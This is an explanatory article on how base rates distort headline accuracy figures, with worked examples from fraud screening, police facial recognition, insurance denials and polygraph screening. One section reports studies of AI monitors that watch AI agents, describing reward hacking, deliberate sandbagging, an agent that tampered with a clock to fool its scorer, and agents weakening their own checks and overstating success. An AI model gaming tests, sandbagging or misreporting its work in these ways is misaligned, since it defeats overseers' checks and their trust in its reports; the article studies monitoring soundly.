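# What a headline accuracy figure hides when humans review AI outputs at scale

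## Accuracy, base rates and the two kinds of review queue

Organisations use AI systems to sort items (insurance claims, bank transfers, X-rays) and write drafts (letters, clinical notes, computer code) in bulk. People who sell or defend these systems tend to quote a single accuracy figure, such as "98% accurate", and add that a person checks the output. Both statements can be true even when most of a system's alarms are false, or when hundreds of its errors go out every week under somebody's signature. The reasons are largely arithmetical, and doctors and weather forecasters worked out most of the arithmetic and much of the vocabulary long before anyone applied them to AI.

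### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A yes-or-no test checks for some property, such as fraud in a claim, cancer in a scan or a mistake in a draft. Comparing its results with the truth gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is an item that has the property and that the test flags. A false positive is an item that the test flags even though it lacks the property. A false negative is an item that has the property but that the test doesn't flag, and a true negative is an item that lacks the property and that the test doesn't flag. The usual measures are all fractions made from these four counts, and they differ mainly in which items the denominator includes.

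- Accuracy is the share of all items, positive and negative, that the system classifies correctly.
- The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of items that truly have the property.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Computer scientists call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system flags. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.
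- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. In computer science this is precision.

Most systems score each item and flag those above a threshold, so moving the threshold can change all of these except the base rate.

The rates can differ widely on the same data, so a true figure can mislead when quoted alone. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, work through a study of 2,162 men who had both a biopsy for prostate cancer and a cheaper test that might have spared them the biopsy. The cheaper test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer and 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it. Its sensitivity is 98%, its false positive rate 84%, its positive predictive value 26% and its accuracy 35%.

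### A fraud screen that is 99% accurate

In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 (1 in 1,000) are fraudulent. An AI system screens every claim with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

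The system classifies 900 frauds and 989,010 honest claims correctly, which gives an accuracy of 99.0%. But only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or 8.3%, are correct, so it flags about 11 honest claims for every fraud it catches. Most flags are wrong, even though the system catches 90% of frauds and flags only 1% of honest claims, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1.

A program that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate in place of the system, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 frauds. Google similarly warns in its machine learning course that when 1% of items are positive, a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

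The point goes back to 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States were correct. Murphy (1996) pools the results in *The Finley Affair*. Finley made 2,803 forecasts and predicted a tornado in 100 of them, of which 28 came true, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley's paper came out, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

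A system is more accurate than a program that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are right, because each true positive adds one correct answer and each false positive removes one. Finley's forecasts and the fraud screen both fail that test.

Finley's forecasts and the fraud screen both had value, but accuracy is a poor measure of how much better they were than flagging nothing. A claim that the screen flags is about 83 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random, and reviewers now see 900 frauds that the flag-nothing program would have paid. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, who also answered Finley in 1884, proposed subtracting the false positive rate from the sensitivity. On that measure Finley scores 0.52, the fraud screen scores 0.89, and flagging nothing scores zero.

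### The same system at other base rates

Positive predictive value follows from the other rates by Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence should change a probability:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all items that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, correctly or not. For the insurer, that is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083. The figures below show the results for a million claims when the system stays the same and only the fraud rate changes.

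| Base rate | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

The number of frauds falls tenfold from each row to the next, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most claims are honest in every row. Accuracy stays within a percentage point, while a flag goes from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong. When the target is rare, accuracy nearly equals specificity because almost all the items are innocent.

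The same arithmetic applies wherever people screen for something uncommon. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the same figures as the 1-in-100 row for a detector of AI-made images and video, with about 48% of flagged items expected to be synthetic. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written essays with a 5% false positive rate. If 100 essays in 10,000 are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags about 495 human-written ones, so 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right.

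The same pattern appears in real deployments. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, Welsh police ran facial-recognition software over the faces of about 170,000 fans. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports that the software flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them, so only 7% of its flags were right, slightly less than for the invented insurer.

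Academic conferences have a newer version of this problem, because they have begun to use automatic checkers to screen submissions for references invented by language models. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested thirteen independent checkers, twelve of them language models, and found false positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. At a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference, only about 16% of the best checker's flags would be right. That checker does so well partly because it rarely flags anything, and it misses about half of the bad references. The exact rates deserve some caution because most of the bad references in the test were synthetic, and rewording the prompt alone moved a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

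The table above holds sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed while the base rate changes, but both can shift when the population changes. Textbooks generally make the same simplification, and Monaghan and colleagues call both rates stable "for all intents and purposes", though they acknowledge this exception. Kim and colleagues found such a shift when they moved from papers of 2021–2023 to papers of 2024–2025, which were too recent to be in many of the models' training data. The false positive rate of one model, GPT-5.1, rose from 41% to 76% because it tended to flag unfamiliar papers. A buyer who applies Bayes' rule using the correct local base rate and the seller's figures for everything else may therefore still get a result that is too optimistic.

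### Why people overlook the base rate

Psychologists call the tendency to underweight this information base-rate neglect. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* describes one explanation, that people swap the question for an easier one. When asked which group somebody probably belongs to, they judge how well the description fits the stereotype. With tests, people also confuse two percentages, reading "the system flags 90% of frauds" as "90% of flags are frauds".

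Professional training offers only weak protection. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students and found no significant difference between the groups. On every problem, at least 65% of participants answered incorrectly. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, told 28 radiologists the base rate of cancer and the hit and false alarm rates of an imaginary cancer detector. Their estimates of the chance of cancer were 30 percentage points too high on average. Base-rate neglect explains only part of this error, since they overestimated even when the detector could not miss a cancer and had found none.

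Experience does not reliably help either. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) found that the error persists despite ample feedback, because a wrong picture of the problem makes people confident and they stop paying attention to it. People do better with counts than with percentages, but most still get the answer wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved these problems when they saw probabilities and 24% when they saw numbers of cases.

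### Flag queues and approval queues

"A person checks the output" can describe two different jobs. In a flag queue, such as the insurer's 10,890 flagged claims, people check the items a machine has marked as suspect. In an approval queue, people must approve every output a machine produces.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish human roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing goes out without the person's approval, the person is a "gate". If the output goes out unless the person stops or changes it, the person is a "switch". People use the more common labels, human "in the loop" and human "on the loop", too loosely to distinguish these roles reliably. A reviewer in an approval queue is by definition a gate. A reviewer in a flag queue is a gate if the insurer holds each flagged claim until somebody clears it, and a switch if the insurer pays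 on schedule unless somebody objects. Nobody reviews the 989,110 claims without a flag.

In a second invented example, this time of an approval queue, an AI system drafts 10,000 replies to customers a week, and a person must approve each one before it goes out. The system is "98% accurate", meaning that 98 drafts in 100 are right, so 200 are wrong every week. The reviewer is now the test, and the wrong drafts they are looking for have a base rate of 1 in 50. A reviewer who approves everything is the human counterpart of the flag-nothing program, making the correct decision 98% of the time and catching none of the 200 wrong drafts. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that a gate people pass "as a matter of routine" supplies no oversight at all.

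Most flags in the queue are false alarms. If every flag takes about the same time to review, the insurer's reviewers spend about 92% of their time on honest claims. They also cannot catch the 100 frauds the system failed to flag, because those never enter the queue. There may also be more flags than people can review. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks through many separate actions, cannot wait for a person to approve each step; *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such approval "impossible by construction". Developers therefore rely on automatic monitors. At the AI company Anthropic, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

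In the approval queue, by contrast, missing a bad draft does more harm than rejecting a good one. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a good draft wastes a little time on a rewrite. A reviewer who misses a bad one sends it to a customer with a person's approval, and if reviewers catch half of the 200 bad drafts each week, 100 still go out. Some errors are also harder to see than others. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes from speech, singles out omissions, which a clinician can catch only by noticing that something is missing from the page.

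People don't always accept drafts as written. In the hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of 919 messages, and fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of its text. But the study covered only about nine messages per clinician over sixteen weeks, and clinicians were free to ignore the draft, so its results may not apply to someone who has to clear a few hundred drafts by the end of the day.

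## Finding out what a quoted accuracy figure measures

"98% accurate" may mean that a system classifies 98 items in 100 correctly, that it catches 98% of frauds, or that 98% of its alarms are right. It may even refer to a score of 0.98 on a scale that doesn't count errors. A seller can honestly say any of these, but they describe very different systems. Six questions usually establish what a figure means, and they work best in this order:

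1. Which metric is it?
2. What is the denominator? Errors per item scanned and errors per alarm can differ a thousandfold.
3. At which threshold did the system produce it?
4. What mix of cases did the testers use, and how common was the target among them?
5. Who decided which answers were right?
6. Does it describe the machine alone, or the machine together with a human reviewer?

The same questions apply when somebody quotes a figure against a system.

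### Live facial recognition in London

Police forces use live facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist, such as suspects and offenders under court orders. A camera films a street, and software compares each passing face with the watchlist. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the system alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six facial recognition trials by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, and published an independent report in 2019. They could assess 42 alerts, of which officers had verified eight as correct. Press reports divided the other 34 by the 42 alerts and gave an error rate of 81%. For the same trials, the force divided its errors by all the faces scanned and gave a rate of about 0.1%. An officer looking at an alert needs the error rate per alert, while somebody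 deciding whether to walk past the camera needs the rate per face.

The 81% counts all of the other 34 alerts as wrong, but nobody showed that they were. Officers judged 16 of the 42 alerts not credible and stopped nobody, and they lost four more people in the crowd. They checked the identity of the people in the remaining 22 alerts and found that the software had been right about eight and wrong about 14, an error rate of 64%. But that figure depends on the officers' judgment as well as the software, because they had already dismissed 16 alerts. If they were right about all 16, the software was wrong in 71% to 81% of its alerts, depending on how many of the four lost people it had identified correctly.

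The force's recent results are far better, and most of its alerts are now correct. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and raised ten false alerts, or 0.0003% of faces. The announcement omits the total number of alerts, but it reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests, none of them following a false alert. If each arrest followed its own alert, at least 962 alerts were correct and at most about 1% of all alerts were wrong. The force's 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives a similar figure of 12 false alerts "last year". The force produced these counts itself, whereas outsiders assessed the 2019 trials, but no plausible difference in counting could account for so large an improvement.

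This happened even though the police arrested only about 1 in 3,100 of the people they scanned, a rate between the two lowest base rates in the insurer's table. The flags are mostly right because the false positive rate, about 1 in 300,000, is roughly a hundred times lower than that. The insurer's fraud screen has a false positive rate of 1 in 100 and a fraud rate of 1 in 1,000, so most of its flags are wrong. As a rule of thumb, most flags are right if the false positive rate is below the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity, and most are wrong if it is above. A buyer with a rare target can therefore start by asking whether the supplier has shown a false positive rate lower than the base rate. A test on a few hundred items is too small to show that when the target is one in several thousand.

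The officers who review the alerts also have few mistakes to correct. They didn't stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged, and they spoke to each of the other six for under five minutes. The lack of arrests from these false alerts reflects the officers' decisions as well as the software's accuracy, but a salesperson could easily present it as a measure of the software alone.

A low error rate per face does not guarantee useful alerts, as two other deployments show. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture such as lampposts. The pilot led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The British Transport Police, who cover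 the railways, ran a trial at London stations that had produced one false alert and no matches by June, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Arrests | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 10 | 0.0003% | 962 | at most 1.0% |
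| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 173 | at most 0.6% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0 | 100% |

The error rate per face alone would make the three deployments look equally good. The station trial did not improve much afterwards. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

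It is hard to say why the stations did so badly. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, so perhaps few people on the railway watchlist passed through the stations, or perhaps some did and the software missed them. Nobody counts the wanted people who walk past a camera without setting off an alert, so the street figures don't include sensitivity. A force can cut its false alerts as far as it likes by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. A false positive rate therefore means little without the sensitivity at the same threshold.

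A correct alert may also be of no use. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, argues in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people whom the Metropolitan Police's system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some people are on the watchlist because they are under court conditions, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026, in which the force scanned 85,831 faces and received 42 alerts. Officers confirmed 41 as correct and recorded none as false, so the software was almost certainly right every time. Of the 41 confirmed alerts, 14 led to arrests, 13 to other outcomes and 14, about a third, to no action.

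A low overall rate can also hide which people the errors affect. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of scanned faces that belonged to black people. If the share was half, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18; if it was a quarter, about one time in 2,400.

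### AI models that monitor AI agents

Developers can use AI models to monitor AI agents. The monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and people review the transcripts that score highest. Researchers most often quote a monitor's AUC, the area under its ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging a transcript changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random bad transcript gets a higher score than a random innocent one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

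Suppose a monitor gives two bad transcripts scores of 9 and 6 out of 10, and three innocent ones scores of 7, 3 and 1. The bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and an innocent transcript, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 5, the monitor catches both bad transcripts and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 8, it catches one and raises no false alarms. The AUC is 0.83 at either threshold, and it would stay the same if a million more innocent transcripts arrived with the same spread of scores, although a third of them would set off false alarms at the lower threshold. AUC is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but a review team can't work out its workload from it.

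METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, released a dataset called MALT in October 2025 to measure how well monitors work. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Some show reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score by cheating, and others show sandbagging, where it deliberately performs worse than it could. The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

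METR also gave the figures that a review team needs. It estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, so a monitor with an AUC of 0.96 still missed about one case of reward hacking in eight. Some of the missed cases were blatant. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor gave this transcript a suspicion score of zero, with the incorrect explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

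The mix of cases in MALT limits what these percentages can predict. METR found only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so the estimates are noisy, and it found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging. It therefore instructed a model to sandbag and had another model edit mentions of those instructions out of the reasoning. METR warns that real sandbagging could be much subtler. In the main results, each monitor only had to separate one kind of misbehaviour from entirely innocent runs, whereas a working monitor would also encounter other kinds. Monitors were also noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the agent's reasoning.

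Errors in the labels used to score a monitor can easily distort its false positive rate, as MALT shows. People reviewed only 2,690 of the transcripts. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are innocent but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. If METR had tested monitors on the unreviewed transcripts, a perfect monitor would have flagged that 6% and appeared to have a 6% false positive rate, worse than the 5% that METR's staff could handle. METR avoided the problem by testing only on the reviewed transcripts. A supplier without a reviewed set can't tell a false alarm from a true case that its labellers missed.

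*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison of monitors for reward hacking, using a benchmark that combines eleven public datasets. It tested six language models on about 5,000 responses, about half of them bad and half innocent. The best AUC was 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both had an AUC of 0.960, but at the same threshold Gemini flagged 2.2% of the innocent responses and Grok flagged 9.4%. (The comparison is slightly inexact because Grok was taken off the market before the researchers could run it on MALT.) The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUC of 0.817 and flagged 35% of the innocent responses. Its scores were generally high, so a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more of the cheating.

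The benchmark also shows how much a headline figure depends on the mix of cases. Qwen 3.5 Flash was 93% accurate overall. It was 80% accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long transcripts in which agents use tools, and 96% accurate on everything else. Its overall score is close to 96% because the long transcripts made up less than a fifth of the test. If they had made up half, it would have scored 88%. The three other strong models with complete results also did worse on the long transcripts, by 11 to 13 percentage points. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in several ways, so the length of the transcripts may not be the cause. Even so, the 80% is more relevant to a company that wants to monitor agents.

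Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's test in October 2026 with two of the original monitors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitor caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. GPT-5 was also the best monitor in METR's own test, so newer models do not explain the rise from 87%. Even at 98%, the share of flags that are correct depends on how often agents misbehave. METR says that the proportions in MALT do not show how often that happens, because its staff went looking for bad transcripts.

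For 10,000 transcripts, a monitor with a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% would give these results:

| Base rate | Bad transcripts caught | Innocent transcripts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 1 in 50 | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 2% |

Real coding sessions seem to be closest to the middle row. In a public collection of them, an AI judge found that agents had seriously weakened the checks on their own work in 1.9% of sessions and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. These behaviours overlap with reward hacking but are not the same, and including milder cases would raise the rates. The rates also vary widely between users, and one user accounted for almost half of the serious cases of weakened checks. At a base rate of about 2%, reviewers would open two or three harmless transcripts for every bad one,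 which a team might well accept if each takes a few minutes. At 1 in 1,000, they would open about 50. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. Any such ratio depends on the base rate, and this one implies a base rate of about 3.3% if sensitivity is 98% and the false positive rate is 5%.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second point holds within limits. At a true rate of 2%, the monitor in the table would flag 6.9% of transcripts. An analyst who knows its error rates can recover the 2% by subtracting the 5% false positive rate and dividing by 0.93 (the sensitivity minus the false positive rate), without knowing which flags are wrong. But if the false positive rate on the company's own transcripts were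 actually 6%, the same calculation would give about 3%. The analyst has to know the false positive rate more precisely when misbehaviour is rarer.

### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

In November 2023 the estates of two deceased patients sued the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used it to cut off elderly patients' care while knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Many news stories have repeated the 90% figure, often without giving its source.

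The figure covers only denials that patients appealed. According to the complaint, more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal to the insurer or to a federal administrative law judge. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Taking both numbers at face value, out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody has examined the other 9,980, so the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

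The appealed denials are probably not typical. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, as do families with the time and money to fight, and this pushes the reversal rate above the error rate for all denials. But some patients are too ill to appeal, and others go home or pay for the care themselves. Their denials may be just as wrong, and the reversal rate leaves them out.

The 90% figure is also a share of denials, so it leaves out every case in which the insurer paid, and it does not measure how far off the algorithm's estimate of a patient's stay was. The people who hear an appeal may see medical records that the first reviewer lacked, so a reversal does not always mean that the original decision was unreasonable. If UnitedHealth's account is right, each denial came from a person who had seen the algorithm's estimate, so the 90% reflects the person and the algorithm together.

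High reversal rates are also common elsewhere. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied requests for advance approval in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. In 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 81.7% of the denials appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm played a part. The 90% is only somewhat above this industry rate, so it is weak evidence about nH Predict in particular. It is still a good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 400 of them, which would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

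The same kind of selection can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 replies the company's AI drafts each week are wrong, but only 20 draw complaints, because most customers who get a wrong answer don't complain. The supplier might call the drafts 99.8% accurate, when the true figure is 98%. The problem is harder in predictive policing, where nobody observes some of the outcomes.

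### What a supplier should disclose

A buyer needs enough from the supplier to redo the arithmetic for their own cases. At a minimum that means:

- the version of the system, the date of the test and the threshold;
- the four counts at that threshold (true and false positives, true and false negatives), and the number of items that nobody could resolve;
- how the testers chose the items, and separate counts for each main type of case;
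- who labelled the items, what information they had, and how often a second labeller disagreed;
- separate results for the machine alone and for the machine with its reviewers.

Greater Manchester Police's register comes fairly close to this for a system in daily use. Each row lists the watchlist size, faces scanned, alerts and outcomes, and separates confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones. That separation would have settled much of the argument over the 81%. The register cannot show false negatives, which have to be measured in a separate test where the testers know who is on the watchlist. Such tests often overstate how well a system will do in the field.

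For the insurer, an adequate disclosure might read: "In March we tested version 4 at a threshold of 0.7 on 5,000 randomly chosen claims. Two investigators, who did not see the scores, found 40 of them fraudulent. The system flagged 36 of the 40, and 50 of the 4,960 honest claims." From this the insurer can calculate a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 1% and a positive predictive value of 42%. It can also see that frauds were eight times as common in the test as among its own claims, so about 8% of flags on its own claims would be right. Finally, it can see from the raw counts that the 90% is uncertain, because with only 40 frauds in the test, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

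A system that writes drafts for an approval queue usually has no threshold, so the definition of an error matters more. A wrong refund amount and a clumsy sentence should not count the same. The buyer should also ask whether the supplier counts a draft as correct whenever a reviewer approves it unchanged. If 200 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 100 of those, that method gives an accuracy of 99%, or 100% if the reviewers stop reading and approve everything.

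## Choosing a threshold when the target is rare: the polygraph evaluation

Even if a supplier discloses everything, the buyer still has to choose a threshold. One of the most careful studies of that choice predates modern AI. It examined the polygraph, or lie detector, which US agencies use to look for spies among their own staff. The machine records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. If the person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions than to comparison questions, the examiner may judge them deceptive. A failed test in effect flags the employee, and investigators then have to find out whether the flag is right.

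The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began to screen employees by polygraph in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the labs. Many of the labs' scientists distrusted the test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is a scientific committee's review of the evidence on whether the polygraph measures what it is supposed to measure, especially when an agency screens employees and job applicants without a particular crime in mind.

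### What the 57 studies could show

The committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All dealt with a specific incident, typically a mock crime that volunteers acted out and then denied. Only four resembled screening, in that they added generic questions after the incident. The committee found only one field study that directly addressed the screening of job applicants, and it was flawed. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that the main US science funders normally require.

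The National Research Council still concluded that the results of these studies were clearly better than chance. Its committee plotted results from 52 laboratory datasets alongside two ROC curves, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.91. The report calls the AUC an "accuracy index", but an index of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the test's verdicts are right.

The committee expected the polygraph to be less accurate in real use than in either laboratory or field studies. Laboratory tests vary much less than real ones, and a volunteer who lies about a mock theft has little to lose. The committee found neither a convincing theory nor data to support polygraph examiners' argument that these low stakes make laboratory figures too low because real suspects are more motivated. In field studies, the examiner often already knows the evidence, and the test can influence the outcome that researchers later use to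 judge whether it was right. For example, a failed test may prompt a confession, which then counts as proof that the test was right. Researchers may also never learn that someone who passed was lying.

Screening is harder still because its questions are less specific. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may trouble an honest employee who once said slightly too much at dinner. Two people with the same minor lapse can react quite differently to that question, and a trained spy may learn to control the reactions the machine records. The agencies also hadn't settled what counted as a success. According to the National Research Council, they sometimes judged the test by how well it detected serious violations and sometimes by how well it drew out admissions of any size.

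The committee couldn't say how large the overestimate was. So in its main calculation, it worked out how useful the test would be if its AUC were 0.90, which the committee considered better than any polygraph would achieve in the field.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The calculation uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. An agency could set a low, "suspicious" threshold that catches most spies, or a high, "friendly" one that avoids flagging most loyal employees.

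| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The suspicious threshold correctly classifies 8 spies and 8,392 loyal employees, or 84.0% of the 10,000 people. The friendly threshold correctly classifies 2 spies and 9,951 loyal employees, or 99.5%. A buyer who compared the two by accuracy would choose the friendly threshold, which misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate. Peirce's measure, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is higher for the suspicious threshold (0.64) than for the friendly one (0.20).

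Neither measure is enough to choose a threshold, because the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Moving from the friendly threshold to the suspicious one catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. That could be worthwhile for a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, provided that investigators can then identify the spy and the loyal employees can keep their careers.

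### Deriving the false positive rates

Given the AUC and the share of spies the agency wants to catch, anyone can approximately reproduce the numbers of loyal employees who fail. The National Research Council used the simplest common model, in which the scores of truthful and deceptive people form two bell curves of equal width. The calculation takes five steps.

1. Measure scores in standard deviations, and place the average truthful person at 0 and the average deceptive person at *d*.
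2. Find *d* from the AUC. If one person of each kind takes the test, the difference between their scores has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that the deceptive person scores higher, which is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.90 requires *d*/√2 = 1.28, so *d* = 1.81.
3. Place the threshold. To catch 80% of spies it must lie 0.84 standard deviations below the spies' average, at 1.81 − 0.84 = 0.97.
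4. Read off the false positive rate, which is the share of truthful people who score above 0.97. This is 16.6%, or about 1,660 of the 9,990 loyal employees.
5. Repeat for the other setting. To catch only 20% of spies, the threshold must lie at 1.81 + 0.84 = 2.65. About 0.4% of truthful people score higher than that, or 40 employees.

The committee's own false-positive counts are 1,598 and 39. The first differs more from the count calculated here, but rounding could explain the difference. A threshold that catches 79% of spies would produce almost exactly 1,598 false positives, and 79% of ten spies still rounds to eight.

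The model also gives the threshold that maximises accuracy, which is the score at which a person who fails is as likely to be a spy as not. When one person in 1,000 is a spy, that score is so high that the test would catch only about one in 500 spies. A supplier who tunes a fraud detector for accuracy can unintentionally produce one that also misses nearly all its targets.

The committee warned readers not to take its numbers literally, since it chose the model for convenience, but it thought any realistic curve would give results of the same order of magnitude. The 0.4% probably deserves the most caution because it comes from the far end of the truthful people's bell curve, where a few unusually nervous employees could change the rate considerably. Only a test on a great many innocent people would reveal such employees.

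### The false positive index

The National Research Council summarised the trade-off in one number, the false positive index, which is the number of false positives for each true case caught. It equals 200 at the suspicious threshold (1,598 ÷ 8) and about 20 at the friendly one (39 ÷ 2). In general:

False positive index = (false positive rate ÷ sensitivity) × ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate)

The first bracket depends on the test and its threshold. The second is the number of innocent people for each guilty one, so it depends only on the population. Positive predictive value is 1 ÷ (1 + index).

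The table below gives the index for tests at three levels of quality, under the same bell-curve model, with each test's threshold set to catch half of the guilty.

| AUC | Base rate 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 7 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 23 | 234 |
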